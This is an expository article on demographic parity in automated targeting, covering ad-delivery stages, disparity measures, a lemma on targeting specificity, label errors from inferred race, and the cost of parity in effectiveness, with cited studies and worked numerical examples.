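# Demographic parity in the outcomes of automated targeting, and its cost in overall effectiveness

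## What demographic parity means in a targeting system

Demographic parity is a standard of fairness for any process that picks people from a larger population. A process meets it when the people picked have the same mix of groups as the population. For example, if half of a city's adults are women, half of the adults picked must be women. Computer scientists also call it statistical parity, and *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines it under that name.

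Much targeting is now automated. Social media platforms use software to determine which users see an advertisement, and governments use scoring models to choose which households to offer aid and which tax returns to audit. The people who run these systems generally want the best results for their money. A system tuned only for that aim often reaches one group far more than another, because some groups cost less to reach, respond more often, or more often have the trait being targeted. Correcting this imbalance usually makes the system less effective overall. If the targeting tool (the list, score or delivery algorithm that selects people) is too imprecise, no budget is large enough to correct the imbalance.

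An advertising campaign counts people at several points between the budget and the final response, and the mix of groups can change at each point. We therefore have to specify which count parity applies to before asking how much it reduces effectiveness.

### One campaign, stage by stage

Gelauff, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Advertising for Demographically Fair Outcomes*, describe social media advertising campaigns they ran for two cities in North Carolina to bring residents in to vote on how to spend part of the public budget. They aimed for the voters to match each city's adults in race and age. Suppose a similar city has 100,000 adults, 40% in group A and 60% in group B, and $2,000 to spend on advertisements.

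| Stage | Group A | Group B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in the city | 40,000 | 60,000 | 40% |
| Eligible audience | 24,000 | 48,000 | 33% |
| Money spent | $800 | $1,200 | 40% |
| Impressions | 80,000 | 150,000 | 35% |
| Reach | 10,000 | 30,000 | 25% |
| Clicks | 400 | 900 | 31% |
| Outcomes (votes) | 40 | 180 | 18% |

The eligible audience consists of the users who fit the advertiser's targeting choices, before the platform decides who sees the advertisement. In the invented city, 60% of group A and 80% of group B have accounts, so A is already underrepresented. Real platforms have similar gaps. According to Pew Research Center, 70% of US adults used Facebook in June 2026. Pew's 2025 survey put the figure at 78% for women and 63% for men, as reported by JCK, a jewellery trade magazine. An advertiser can try to get round these gaps by uploading a list of named people, which the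 platform matches to accounts to create what Meta calls a custom audience. But matching can also skew the audience. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues uploaded lists that were half Black and half White, and the matched audiences were about 43% Black and 57% White.

Our city notices the gap and runs a separate campaign for each group, with 40% of the money behind group A. This achieves parity in spending, but group A gets less than 40% of the impressions (appearances of the advertisement on somebody's screen), because a thousand impressions cost $10 in group A and $8 in group B. Prices differ because the platform auctions each slot, and other advertisers bid more for some users than for others. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) ran identical advertisements to the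 same Facebook audience and varied only the budget. Men made up over 55% of the people who saw the advertisements when budgets were very low, and under 45% when budgets were high. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) met the same problem with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google. When they aimed campaigns at men and women separately and split the money, men accounted for 49.9% of spending but 52.2% of impressions. The most likely explanation is that showing the advertisements to women cost more, but Google's system is too opaque for them to prove it.

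Price only partly determines who sees an advertisement. Budgets rarely cover the whole eligible audience, so the platform chooses a subset, and *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) points out that this choice is not random. Imana and colleagues explain that Meta's auction ranks an advertisement by its bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will act, plus a score for the advertisement's quality. A prediction that men will click therefore has much the same effect as a higher bid for men. Ali and colleagues found that, with identical targeting, a bodybuilding advertisement reached an audience more than 80% male and a cosmetics advertisement reached one more than 90% female.

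Reach counts the different people who see the advertisement. In the table, the platform shows it eight times to each person it reaches in group A and five times to each in group B, so A accounts for 35% of impressions but 25% of the people reached. Imana and colleagues give an extreme example in which an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has perfect parity in impressions.

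In group A, 4% of the people reached click, compared with 3% in group B, which raises A's share at this stage. But only one in ten of A's clickers votes, compared with one in five of B's, so A ends with 18% of the votes. Differences in response can be much larger. Gelauff and colleagues found that votes per dollar differed by a factor of more than six between a campaign aimed at African American voters and one aimed at all other voters. *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues, 2023) reports on ads in San Diego for a service that helps people apply for food aid. Each completed application cost 1.4 times as much from the Spanish-language campaign as from the English one under one of Google's bidding methods, and 3.8 times as much under another.

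An advertiser can also deliberately meet parity at one stage but not at another. Dwork and colleagues describe an advertiser who shows a product to equal fractions of two groups, but picks the people likely to want it in one group and the people unlikely to want it in the other, so exposure meets parity but clicks do not. A milder mismatch can result from an ordinary campaign setting. The state agency's original Google campaigns differed only in that one bid for clicks and the other for conversions, meaning a further click on something useful within the agency's website. Men received 55.0% of the impressions in the click campaign and 48.6% in the conversion campaign.

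So an advertiser has to choose the stage at which to seek parity. Gelauff and colleagues leave open whether the right target is equal spending, equal impressions or equal participation, but they chose participation for their own cities. For a public vote, it is hard to see the case for anything else, because the votes decide which projects get money. Parity at this last stage is *outcome parity*. A platform is least able to deliver this kind by itself, because it usually cannot see who voted.

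### Equal rates, matching shares and the choice of population

There are two common ways to define demographic parity. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, define it by selection rates: the fraction of each group that the system selects must be the same. The other definition compares shares, as in the table: each group's share of the people selected must equal its share of the population. These are the same condition, and a line of arithmetic shows why:

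A's share of outcomes = A's share of the population × (A's rate ÷ the overall rate)

In the invented city, group A's rate is 40 votes from 40,000 adults, or 1 per thousand. Group B's rate is 3 per thousand, and the city's is 2.2. Multiplying 40% by 1/2.2 gives 18%, the figure in the table. The shares match only when the fraction in brackets is one, which is true for every group only when all groups have the same rate.

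But the equivalence holds only if both sides use the same population, and people often change it without noticing. Group A received 35% of the campaign's impressions. The campaign under-served A relative to the city's adults, 40% of whom are in A, but slightly over-served it relative to the eligible audience, 33% of whom are in A. Both comparisons are correct because they use different reference populations, meaning the populations whose group shares define parity.

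The choice of reference population can change an audit's result. Meta's Variance Reduction System, which adjusts who sees housing advertisements, uses the eligible audience. When Imana and colleagues ran their half-and-half lists with that system switched on, Black users received 42% of impressions on average. This was eight percentage points below their share of the uploaded list but only one point below their share of the audience Meta matched, so an auditor could report a clear failure or a near-perfect result from the same delivery. Corpus and Koenecke used the state's population, half men and half women, because the agency wanted to reach residents and was not interested in the make-up of Google's users. Koenecke and colleagues used San Diego adults below the poverty line, since poverty is a fair proxy for eligibility for food aid.

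A narrow reference population can also hide the problem. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) describes a lender who treats all applicants alike after discriminatory screening has kept some people from applying. A measure of parity among applicants leaves those people out. Missing data has a similar effect. Google labels some users' gender as unknown, and Corpus and Koenecke had to leave those users out of their ratio because the state's figures covered only men and women. They suspect that the unlabelled users are more often poor or non-binary.

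### Measuring a shortfall

Exact parity almost never occurs, so we need a measure of distance from it. Three measures are common, and they give different numbers for the same campaign.

The *ratio of selection rates* divides one group's rate by another's, and equals 1 at parity. For votes in the invented city, it is group A's 1 per thousand divided by group B's 3 per thousand, or 0.33. A second measure, which also equals 1 at parity, divides a group's *share of outcomes by its share of the population*. For group A, this is 18% divided by 40%, or 0.45. The second figure is higher because it compares A with the whole city, including A itself, while the first compares A only with B.

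*Variation distance* measures disparity across all the groups at once. It is half the sum of the absolute gaps between each group's share of outcomes and its share of the population, and it is zero at parity. It equals the fraction of outcomes that would have to come from a different group to reach parity. Group A is 22 points under its population share and group B is 22 points over, so the distance is 0.22. Of the 220 votes, group A would have 88 at parity but has 40, and the missing 48 are 22% of the total. Meta's compliance measure for housing advertisements has the same form, applied to impressions.

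The measures can differ widely on real data. About 23% of San Diego's adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish at home, but Spanish speakers made up only about 7% of completed applications under Google's default allocation of the budget. These figures give a ratio of selection rates of about 0.25, a share ratio of 0.30 and a variation distance of 0.16. The variation distance sounds mild because it stays small for any shortfall in a small group, a weakness that Gelauff and colleagues acknowledge. A campaign could entirely miss a group that makes up 2% of the population and still score 0.02, while the share ratio for that group would be zero. The ratios are therefore more useful for small minorities, although the distance has the advantage of summarising the overall mix in one figure.

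Chance complicates all three. Corpus and Koenecke follow earlier audits in counting a campaign as at parity if the 99% confidence interval around men's share includes 50%. The original click campaign failed this test, with 56.3% of spending going to men (interval 55.0% to 57.6%). The set of campaigns that replaced it passed, with 53.2% (interval 49.5% to 56.8%). The gap did shrink, but the original ran for 31 weeks and the replacements for six, and a short, noisy campaign has a wide interval that makes the test easier to pass. Reading the estimate and the interval together is safer than relying on the pass.

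### Recruitment and selection

Targeting systems do two rather different jobs, and parity puts different demands on the tool in each.

The city's campaign is a case of *recruitment*. The city will take any adult resident's vote, and it wants many votes in the right proportions. It measures overall effectiveness, or *utility*, in outcomes per dollar. Here it gets 220 votes for $2,000, or about one for every $9. To change the mix of voters, the tool has to find members of a particular group. Real tools also reach people outside that group, unlike in the table, where the city could aim $800 at group A and reach nobody else. Gelauff and colleagues measure how well a campaign targets a group by its *specificity*, the fraction of the campaign's outcomes that come from that group. If a campaign aimed at group A brings in 100 votes and 70 are from A, its specificity for A is 70%. (In medicine, specificity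 is the fraction of healthy people whom a test correctly clears.) Specificity limits how far the city can change the mix. If every campaign open to the city has a specificity for A below 40%, no division of the budget can raise A's share of the votes to 40%.

In *selection*, the tool must find people with a trait. Weerts and colleagues give the examples of a firm that can interview only some applicants and wants those who would do the job well, and a hospital that offers a preventive treatment with severe side effects and wants to treat only patients who would otherwise fall ill. Utility here is the number of correct picks. The *base rate* is the fraction of a group that has the trait. Suppose the same city has 1,000 emergency grants and 10,000 applicants, 4,000 from group A and 6,000 from group B, and that 20% of A's applicants and 10% of B's are in real need. Demographic parity among applicants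 gives 400 grants to A and 600 to B. The split would be the same if the base rates were swapped, because it doesn't depend on need.

A designer may deliberately choose a criterion that ignores the trait being targeted. Mitchell and colleagues note that the trait may be measured poorly, and more poorly in some groups than in others, or that people may see a real difference in base rates as a product of injustice. But parity fixes only how many people the system picks from each group, not which ones. Dwork and colleagues warn that a firm could meet its numbers by interviewing weak candidates from a minority group, then cite their poor performance as a reason not to hire from that group.

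Two other standards do take the trait into account. *Equal opportunity* requires equal selection rates among the people who qualify, so the same fraction of the 800 needy applicants in group A and of the 600 in group B should get a grant. *Calibration* applies to the score behind the decision. It requires a given score to correspond to the same rate of need in every group, so three in ten applicants with a score of 0.3 should be in need in both A and B. The three standards can conflict when base rates differ between groups.

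Mistakes also have different effects in the two jobs. If an advertisement meant for group A brings in a voter from group B, the city still gets a vote, and the mistake affects only the mix of groups among voters. A grant to a household that did not need it reduces utility, whichever group the household belongs to.

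## Theory: when an imprecise targeting tool cannot reach parity

An advertiser decides how much to spend on each campaign, but not who responds to it. Specificity limits what the advertiser can achieve. If every campaign's specificity for a group is below α, the group's fraction of the population, then the group's share of all outcomes is also below α. Gelauff and colleagues state this lemma without proof, but the proof takes only a few lines.

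Let campaign 1 bring in n₁ outcomes with specificity β₁, campaign 2 bring in n₂ outcomes with specificity β₂, and so on, for a total of N. The group then accounts for n₁β₁ + n₂β₂ + … of the outcomes. Dividing by N gives

group's share of all outcomes = (n₁/N) × β₁ + (n₂/N) × β₂ + …

The fractions n₁/N, n₂/N and so on add up to one, so the group's share is a weighted average of the specificities. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so if even the largest specificity is below α, the group's share is too.

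The budget affects only the weights. Doubling every campaign's outcomes doesn't change the fractions, and moving money between campaigns can shift the average, but only between the lowest and highest specificity.

For a single group, the converse also holds. If one campaign has a specificity above α and another has one below it, some mixture of the two has a specificity of exactly α. If every campaign has a specificity above α, the group is always overrepresented.

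The proof treats specificity as a fixed property of a campaign, but it can vary with budget. Ali and colleagues ran identical advertisements that reached a mostly male audience at low budgets and a mostly female one at high budgets. The lemma still applies if specificity stays below α at every budget the advertiser might set, but a measurement at one budget cannot establish that. People who respond without seeing any advertisement also act as one more campaign, whose size the advertiser cannot change. If their mix is already closer to the population's, each vote from a low-specificity campaign moves the total further from parity.

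### Several groups at once

With several groups, each campaign has an outcome mix, which is a list of each group's share of outcomes, adding up to 100%. The averaging argument applies to every group with the same weights, so parity is reachable only if one set of weights turns the campaigns' mixes into the population's mix. Geometrically, each campaign's mix is a point, and the reachable mixes fill the shape those points span (a triangle, for three campaigns). Parity requires the population's mix to lie inside that shape.

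This requirement is stricter than passing the lemma's test for each group separately, which Gelauff and colleagues describe as necessary but not always sufficient. In an invented example, a city's adults are one-third young, one-third middle-aged and one-third older, and three campaigns are available.

| Campaign aimed at | Young voters | Middle-aged voters | Older voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 45% | 10% | 45% |
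| Middle-aged | 5% | 65% | 30% |
| Older | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Every group passes, because each has a campaign that gives it well over a third of the votes. But no combination of the campaigns gives all three groups a third. Only the campaign for young people can lift their share to a third, and it brings in few middle-aged voters. If the city takes 71% of its votes from that campaign and 29% from the middle-aged one, it gets 33% young, 26% middle-aged and 41% older voters. Taking more from the middle-aged campaign pushes the young below a third, and adding the third campaign lowers both the young and middle-aged shares.

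Scoring voters by age group proves that no other combination works. If each young voter scores 1.5 points, each middle-aged voter 1 point and each older voter none, the average vote at parity scores 0.83. The three campaigns average 0.78, 0.73 and 0.50 points per vote, so no mixture of them can average 0.83. By a standard theorem of geometry, some scoring of this kind exists whenever the population's mix lies outside the reachable shape. A planner can therefore show that parity is out of reach without testing different budgets.

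Parity also depends on the number of campaigns. Two campaigns can produce only the mixes on the line between them, and a target for three groups will almost never lie on that line. Exact parity for a dozen groups generally takes a dozen campaigns. This becomes a real constraint when a city wants parity on combinations of traits, because parity on each trait separately does not guarantee it. A city that is 40% Black and 50% young could match both figures without including a single young Black voter.

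### How precise the tool has to be

Specificity can be calculated only after the outcomes are known. Before then, an advertiser may know roughly what fraction of the money is spent on members of the group, and can ask how large that fraction has to be. The answer below is derived from the definitions and is not a published result.

Suppose a group is a fraction a of the population, and everyone else yields r times as many outcomes per dollar as the group does. If a fraction s of spending goes on the group, its outcomes are proportional to s and everyone else's are proportional to r(1 − s). The group's share of outcomes is

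s ÷ (s + r(1 − s))

Requiring this to be at least a, and solving for s, gives

s ≥ ar ÷ (ar + 1 − a)

When all groups respond equally, r is 1 and the requirement is s ≥ a. The required share rises quickly as r increases. African American residents make up 37% of Durham's population, and Gelauff and colleagues found a more than sixfold gap in votes per dollar in their other city, Greensboro. If we combine these figures for illustration, setting a = 0.37 and r = 6, the group's share of spending must be at least 2.22 ÷ 2.85, or 0.78.

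| Others' outcomes per dollar, relative to the group (r) | Spending share needed for 37% of outcomes | Outcome share if spending share is 37% | Outcome share if spending share is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 60% |
| 2 | 54% | 23% | 43% |
| 3 | 64% | 16% | 33% |
| 6 | 78% | 9% | 20% |

An audience that is 60% African American overrepresents the group in a city that is 37% African American. But if the other members of the audience respond six times as often, African Americans cast only a fifth of the votes. A low specificity therefore does not by itself show that the platform misidentified people, because a fairly accurate tool and a large difference in response can produce the same figure.

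Many advertisers and auditors have no record of anyone's race and have to infer it. The usual method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames with the racial make-up of a person's neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the person belongs to each group. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race the state had recorded. Among those whose estimated probability of being Black exceeded 50%, 47% were White and 3% belonged to other groups. If an advertiser spread money evenly over such a list, about half would go on Black residents. By the formula, their share of outcomes would then fall below 37% if everyone else yielded more than about 1.7 times as many outcomes per dollar. The true threshold may be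 somewhat higher, because the White people on the list often live in the same neighbourhoods as the Black people on it and may respond more like them than other White residents do.

### Share, number and cost

When one campaign is precise enough, the advertiser still has to find the right mixture. Suppose a group makes up 37% of a city. One campaign has a specificity of 0.69, the figure Gelauff and colleagues measured in Durham with a list of African American voters, and a general campaign has an invented specificity of 0.15. If a fraction x of outcomes comes from the precise campaign, parity requires

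0.69x + 0.15(1 − x) = 0.37

which gives x = 0.22 ÷ 0.54, or about 41%.

The 41% is a share of the outcomes, and the share of the budget can differ. Suppose a vote costs $30 in the precise campaign and $10 in the general one. To get 1,000 votes, the city spends $12,210 on 407 votes from the precise campaign and $5,930 on 593 votes from the general one, for a total of $18,140. About two-thirds of the money goes to the precise campaign. If the city instead put 41% of its budget into the precise campaign, it would get only about 19% of its votes from that campaign, and the group would end up with about 25% of the total votes.

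Spending the whole $18,140 on the general campaign would have brought the city 1,814 votes, 272 of them from the group. The mixture brings in 370 votes from the group, increasing both their number and their share, but total votes fall by almost half.

A weaker tool can raise the share while lowering the number. The table adds an invented campaign with a specificity of 21% and a cost of $20 per outcome.

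| Campaign | Cost per outcome | Specificity | Outcomes per $1,000 | Group members per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | $10 | 15% | 100 | 15 |
| Weakly targeted | $20 | 21% | 50 | 10.5 |
| Precise | $30 | 69% | 33 | 23 |

Moving $1,000 from the general campaign to the weakly targeted one raises the group's share of outcomes from 15% to 21%, but reduces its participants from 15 to 10.5. Targeting brings in more participants from the group only if it increases specificity by a larger factor than it increases the cost per outcome. Here the cost doubles, but specificity rises only by a factor of 1.4. Gelauff and colleagues encountered this problem in Durham, where the general campaign brought in more African American votes per dollar than the campaigns aimed at people whom Facebook associated with African American culture.

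Whether a higher share is worth a lower number depends on the purpose. In a vote on public spending, a group's influence comes from its share, so it might gain from a smaller turnout in which it is better represented. That argument is difficult to make for a vaccination drive, where vaccinating 10 people is plainly worse than vaccinating 15. The weakly targeted campaign does not reach parity in either case, because 21% is still below 37%.

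### Ways round the limit

The lemma assumes that the advertiser keeps every outcome, counts each one equally and has only the listed campaigns to choose from. Dropping any of these assumptions can make parity achievable.

The advertiser could cap the overrepresented group. Suppose a campaign with a specificity of 21% brings in 1,000 people. Keeping all 210 from the smaller group and 358 of the other 790 raises the smaller group's share to 37%, but turns away 432 people. A company recruiting a paid survey panel can do this with quotas, but a city could hardly refuse ballots from eligible residents because their group is overrepresented. The cap is also pure levelling down, since the smaller group has 210 participants with or without it.

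Pollsters can instead keep all 1,000 responses and count each one from the smaller group 0.37 ÷ 0.21, or 1.76, times and each of the others 0.80 times. This works if the group members who answered have much the same opinions as those who did not. Gelauff and colleagues note that ethical constraints rule out reweighting in a civic process, where some residents' votes would count for more than others'.

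The remaining option for reaching parity is a more precise tool. A single campaign with high enough specificity overturns the lemma's conclusion for one group. Gelauff and colleagues achieved this by uploading voter lists that recorded race. Advertisers now have fewer ready-made alternatives than they did in 2019, when the experiments ran. According to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting*, Facebook withdrew its multicultural affinity categories in August 2020 and removed more options relating to race in 2022 and 2024. The affinity categories were too inaccurate for parity anyway, at least in Durham, so losing them may matter less than it seems.

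In selection, an imprecise tool doesn't prevent demographic parity, but it makes the decisions less accurate. A lender who knows each applicant's group can always approve the same fraction of each group. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (Garg, Kim and Reingold, 2019) gives an extreme example. A score predicts perfectly who in group A will repay a loan, but gives everyone in group B a 50% chance. The score is calibrated, since half of group B really would repay. If the lender requires a 70% chance of repayment, it approves every good borrower in A and nobody in B. To approve the same fraction of B, it has to pick borrowers from B blindly, and half of them default.

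As a remedy, Garg and colleagues propose *refining* the score, which means adding information that separates people who previously had the same score, while keeping the score calibrated. They prove that if a lender holds utility constant, refinement reduces the disparity between the groups. On this view, some of the effectiveness that seems to be lost to fairness is lost because the lender knows too little about one group. But refinement cannot help where the missing information doesn't exist, and they concede that it may be impossible to tell whether a group is inherently harder to predict or whether the data pipeline has lost more information about it.

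### Purer audiences miss more people

An advertiser can often raise an audience's *precision*, the fraction of its members who belong to the intended group, by narrowing it. *Recall* is the fraction of the group that the audience includes. Raising either one usually lowers the other. In *Precision Paradox*, Ahmadi, Abou Nabout and Skiera (2025) describe an industry divided over how narrowly to target, with some advertisers avoiding targeting altogether and others aiming at very narrow segments.

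*On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* shows how severe the trade-off can be. The researchers uploaded separate lists of Republican and Democratic voters to Facebook and used its planning tool to estimate what share of each list had a given interest. The tool reported an interest in the musician Ted Nugent for 12.3% of the Republicans and 5.2% of the Democrats. In an audience with equal numbers of each party, people with that interest would be about 70% Republican, but a campaign aimed at them would miss 88% of Republicans. Precision also depends on the group's share of the audience. If Republicans were 37% of the audience, precision would fall to 58%.

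With BISG, an advertiser makes the same choice by setting a probability threshold. When Imana, Korolova and Heidemann raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of White people among those labelled Black fell from 47% to 38%. The stricter threshold drops people whose names are not strongly associated with a race. Because BISG also uses addresses, the Black residents it drops are likely to include many who live in mostly White neighbourhoods. A campaign could therefore reach parity in its counts while drawing its Black participants from only some parts of the Black population. Voter lists record race accurately but have a similar weakness, because they leave out people who have never registered.

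Even when a tool is precise enough to make the right mix of outcomes possible, low recall limits how many outcomes the advertiser can get at that mix. The lemma does not include this limit. In the invented city of 100,000 adults, group A has 24,000 members in the eligible audience, and 40 of the 10,000 people the campaign reached in that group voted. If the city used a tool that selected only members of group A but found just a tenth of those eligible, reaching all 2,400 of them would produce about 10 votes at the same rate. For group A to make up 40% of the total, the city could then accept only 15 votes from group B, for a total of 25 votes, compared with 220 in the original campaign.

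Competition can lead firms to target more narrowly. *Algorithmic Targeting and the Precision-Recall Tradeoff* (Iyer, Yao and Zhong, 2026) models firms that compete for the same customers and finds that they choose higher precision and lower recall than a monopolist would, so they miss more of the people who might have been interested. Precision in this model concerns interested customers, not demographic groups.

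The trade-off between precision and recall applies to different settings of one tool. A better tool can improve both at once. *Match Rate Is Not Match Quality* (Konitzer and Rothschild, 2026) gives an invented example in which a retailer hires a vendor to find its 100,000 customers online. One vendor links 90% of the records to somebody, but only 15% of its links lead to the right person, so the retailer reaches 13,500 customers and 76,500 strangers. A second vendor links only 40% of the records but is right 90% of the time, so the retailer reaches 36,000 customers and 4,000 strangers. The second vendor has better precision and recall despite its smaller audience. Retailers often choose the first, because vendors advertise the match rate (the share of records linked) and buyers have no easy way to check the links.

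Konitzer and Rothschild checked links that two leading vendors made in 2019 and 2020 between voter records and mobile devices whose owners had also answered surveys. Age bracket and gender both agreed in 21.8% of one vendor's links and in 23.6% of the links the other vendor labelled as individual matches. Links to random people would agree about 10% of the time. Assuming that correct links always agree, this implies that only about 13% and 15% of the links led to the right person. The figures are old, and the first rests on 119 links. Such errors may also harm targeting by race less than targeting by age or gender, since a wrong person in the right household will often be of the same race. The Durham list campaign used Facebook directly, without such a vendor, and its specificity of 0.69 suggests that the platform's own matching was good enough for targeting by race.

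### Wrong labels and measured parity

So far we have assumed that the advertiser knows which group each respondent belongs to. If the group labels contain errors, measured parity can differ from true parity.

In the simplest case, the errors are unrelated to anything except a person's true group. Suppose a method labels a fraction μ₁ of the group's members as members, and wrongly labels a fraction μ₀ of everyone else as members too. If the group's true share of outcomes is p, then

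measured share = μ₁p + μ₀(1 − p)

An appendix to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) sets out this relationship for probabilistic labels and gives an example with μ₁ = 0.9, μ₀ = 0.1 and a group that makes up half the population. If the group's true share is 95%, its measured share is 86%. With these error rates, the two shares are equal only at 50%. If the labels are calibrated, so that they give the right total for the population, the two shares are equal only at the group's population share.

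Calibrated labels therefore shrink a gap without reversing it. A campaign at parity still measures at parity, and one below α still measures below α, so the lemma's test classifies the campaign correctly even though it understates the shortfall. Without calibration, the test can also misclassify the campaign. If the same error rates applied to a group that makes up 37% of the population, a campaign with a true specificity of 34% would measure at just over 37% and pass. The advertiser can avoid this by labelling the reference population in the same way as the respondents, which raises the group's measured share of the population from 37% to just under 40%.

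Assigning each person to their most likely race is a common cause of miscalibration. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, did this for Florida's registered voters, who report their own race. The method overstated the White share by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. If a Florida city labelled its voters this way and compared them with census figures, a representative turnout could look several points too White. Averaging the estimated probabilities instead cut the errors to 1.4 and 0.8 points.

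The same authors show that, within a single area, mislabelling people's race shrinks the measured gap between two groups by a fraction equal to the sum of two error rates: the share of people labelled A who are really B, and the share labelled B who are really A. If these are 20% and 10%, a true gap of 10 points measures as 7. The result assumes that people's names have no bearing on the outcome once race and area are known.

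Errors can also exaggerate a gap. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) imagine a lender that operates in two neighbourhoods. The rich one has 70 residents from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse. The lender approves everybody in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who guesses group from neighbourhood labels all the rich residents A and all the poor residents B, and measures a gap of 100 points. The mistakes are systematic, because every member of B who got a loan is counted as A.

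These results are compatible. Chasalow and colleagues compare people within one area. In Chen and colleagues' example, the gap is exaggerated because the outcome varies between areas and the auditor uses area to guess the group. Both effects can occur in advertising. If residents of richer neighbourhoods are more likely to respond, labels based on address could overstate a racial gap in outcomes. If a platform's delivery depends on race itself, inferred labels will tend to understate the skew.

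Imana, Korolova and Heidemann prove the second claim for audits that run two advertisements to the same audience and compare who sees them, assuming that delivery responds to people's true race. Errors in the inferred race labels do not create skew where there is none, but they always make existing skew look smaller. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, the platform showed one advertisement to Black users at a fraction of the neutral rate. For fractions between about 0.74 and 0.92, an auditor with true labels detected the skew and one with inferred labels missed it. A correction based on the inference method's known error rates recovered the missed cases. But an auditor can estimate those rates only from a similar population whose race is on record, and few American states include race in their public voter files.

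## Theory: what parity costs in total effectiveness

An official who knows each applicant's group can always achieve parity in selection, but doing so usually reduces the number of correct selections. The size of the reduction depends on how many places have to move from one group to another, and on how much less likely the people who gain those places are to benefit than the people who lose them.

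### One threshold or two

Suppose a training scheme has 400 places and 2,000 applicants, 1,000 each from groups A and B. A score gives each applicant's chance of benefiting. In group A, 300 people have a 0.8 chance and 700 have a 0.3 chance. In group B, 100 people have a 0.8 chance and 900 have a 0.3 chance.

The scheme does best by giving its places to the 400 people with a chance of 0.8. It can then expect 320 successes, meaning places that go to people who benefit. Replacing any of these people with somebody whose chance is 0.3 would lower the expected number of successes by 0.5. The same reasoning applies to any set of scores, so utility is highest when the scheme selects everyone above a single threshold, regardless of group. If the number of places is not fixed, the threshold is the break-even point. For example, a lender who gains $1 from each repaid loan and loses $4 on each default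 should lend to anyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying.

Mitchell and colleagues set out the assumptions behind this result. The score has to be close to the true probability, the total value of the decisions has to be the sum of their separate values, and a given kind of mistake has to count equally whoever suffers it. The last condition often fails. For example, refusing someone a loan for education probably does more damage than refusing a loan of the same size for a holiday home.

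Under the single threshold, 30% of group A and 10% of group B get places. Parity requires 20% of each group, which is 200 people from each. The swapping argument still applies inside each group, so the scheme should take the most promising people in each. In A, all 200 have a chance of 0.8. In B, the scheme takes the 100 people with a chance of 0.8 and then has to take 100 with a chance of 0.3. It therefore applies a threshold of 0.8 to A and 0.3 to B.

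| | Single threshold | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Places for A | 300 | 200 |
| Places for B | 100 | 200 |
| Expected successes in A | 240 | 160 |
| Expected successes in B | 80 | 110 |
| Total successes | 320 | 270 |

Parity reduces total successes by 50, because it moves 100 places from group A to group B, and each move replaces a 0.8 chance of success with a 0.3 chance. Group B gains 30 successes and group A loses 80.

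The scheme can do this well only if it may use group membership when it decides. If it used scores but not groups, it would have to treat everyone with the same score alike. Since A has more high scorers, the selection rates would then match only if high and low scorers had the same chance of a place, and such a lottery yields 160 successes. Richer data would let a group-blind rule do better by using traits that correlate with group, but Mitchell and colleagues report a general result that such rules never beat one that uses group membership openly. However, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* that openly setting different thresholds carries a legal risk.

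Each moved place here reduces the expected number of successes by the same amount, because the scores drop straight from 0.8 to 0.3. When scores vary gradually, the first few moves reduce it very little, because the last person admitted from A and the first person rejected from B have almost the same score. Suppose both scores start at 0.5, and after each move the next person to lose a place scores 0.002 higher and the next person to gain one scores 0.002 lower. Moving 100 places then loses about 20 successes, but moving the first 50 loses only about 5, so the scheme could close half the gap with a quarter of the loss.

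Moving toward parity also reduces effectiveness only slightly in a simulation from *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023). A city has $10,000 to spend on rides for people with court dates, and its Black residents live further from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. The most efficient plan gives Black residents about 30% of the rides and gets 730 more people to court. Raising their share to 50% reduces that number to 710, a loss of under 3%.

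### Better tools and the price of parity

How much parity reduces overall effectiveness also depends on the information available to the targeting tool. In the training scheme, the base rate, meaning the share of a group who would benefit from a place, is 45% for group A and 35% for group B.

| What the tool sees | Best total | Total under parity | Price of parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 160 | 160 | 0 |
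| Group only | 180 | 160 | 20 |
| Group and score | 320 | 270 | 50 |
| Every outcome in advance | 400 | 400 | 0 |

A tool with no information can only pick at random, which on average gives parity and 160 successes. A tool with data only on group membership does best by giving all 400 places to A, for 180 successes. Under parity, it gets 90 successes from A and 70 from B, or 160 in total.

Adding the score raises total successes under parity from 160 to 270, and both groups benefit, with A's successes rising from 90 to 160 and B's from 70 to 110. The number of successes lost to parity also rises, from 20 to 50, but only because the single threshold gains even more from the score. The larger loss therefore doesn't mean that the better tool is worse for fairness.

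The loss from parity does not keep growing as the tool improves. A tool that predicted every outcome correctly could fill 200 places in each group with people who would benefit, so parity would not reduce the total. This is possible because places are scarce. With 800 places, the same tool could achieve 800 successes without parity. Under parity, it would have to give 400 places to B, where only 350 people would benefit, and the total would fall to 750.

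Garg and colleagues prove that refining a calibrated score never lowers utility under parity. If a lender keeps each group's selection rate fixed and ranks people by the refined score, the fraction of selected people who succeed cannot fall in any group, because the refined score keeps all the information in the old one. But the refinement has to hold within each group. Garg and colleagues also construct a score that is more informative for the population as a whole yet loses everything the old score revealed about one group.

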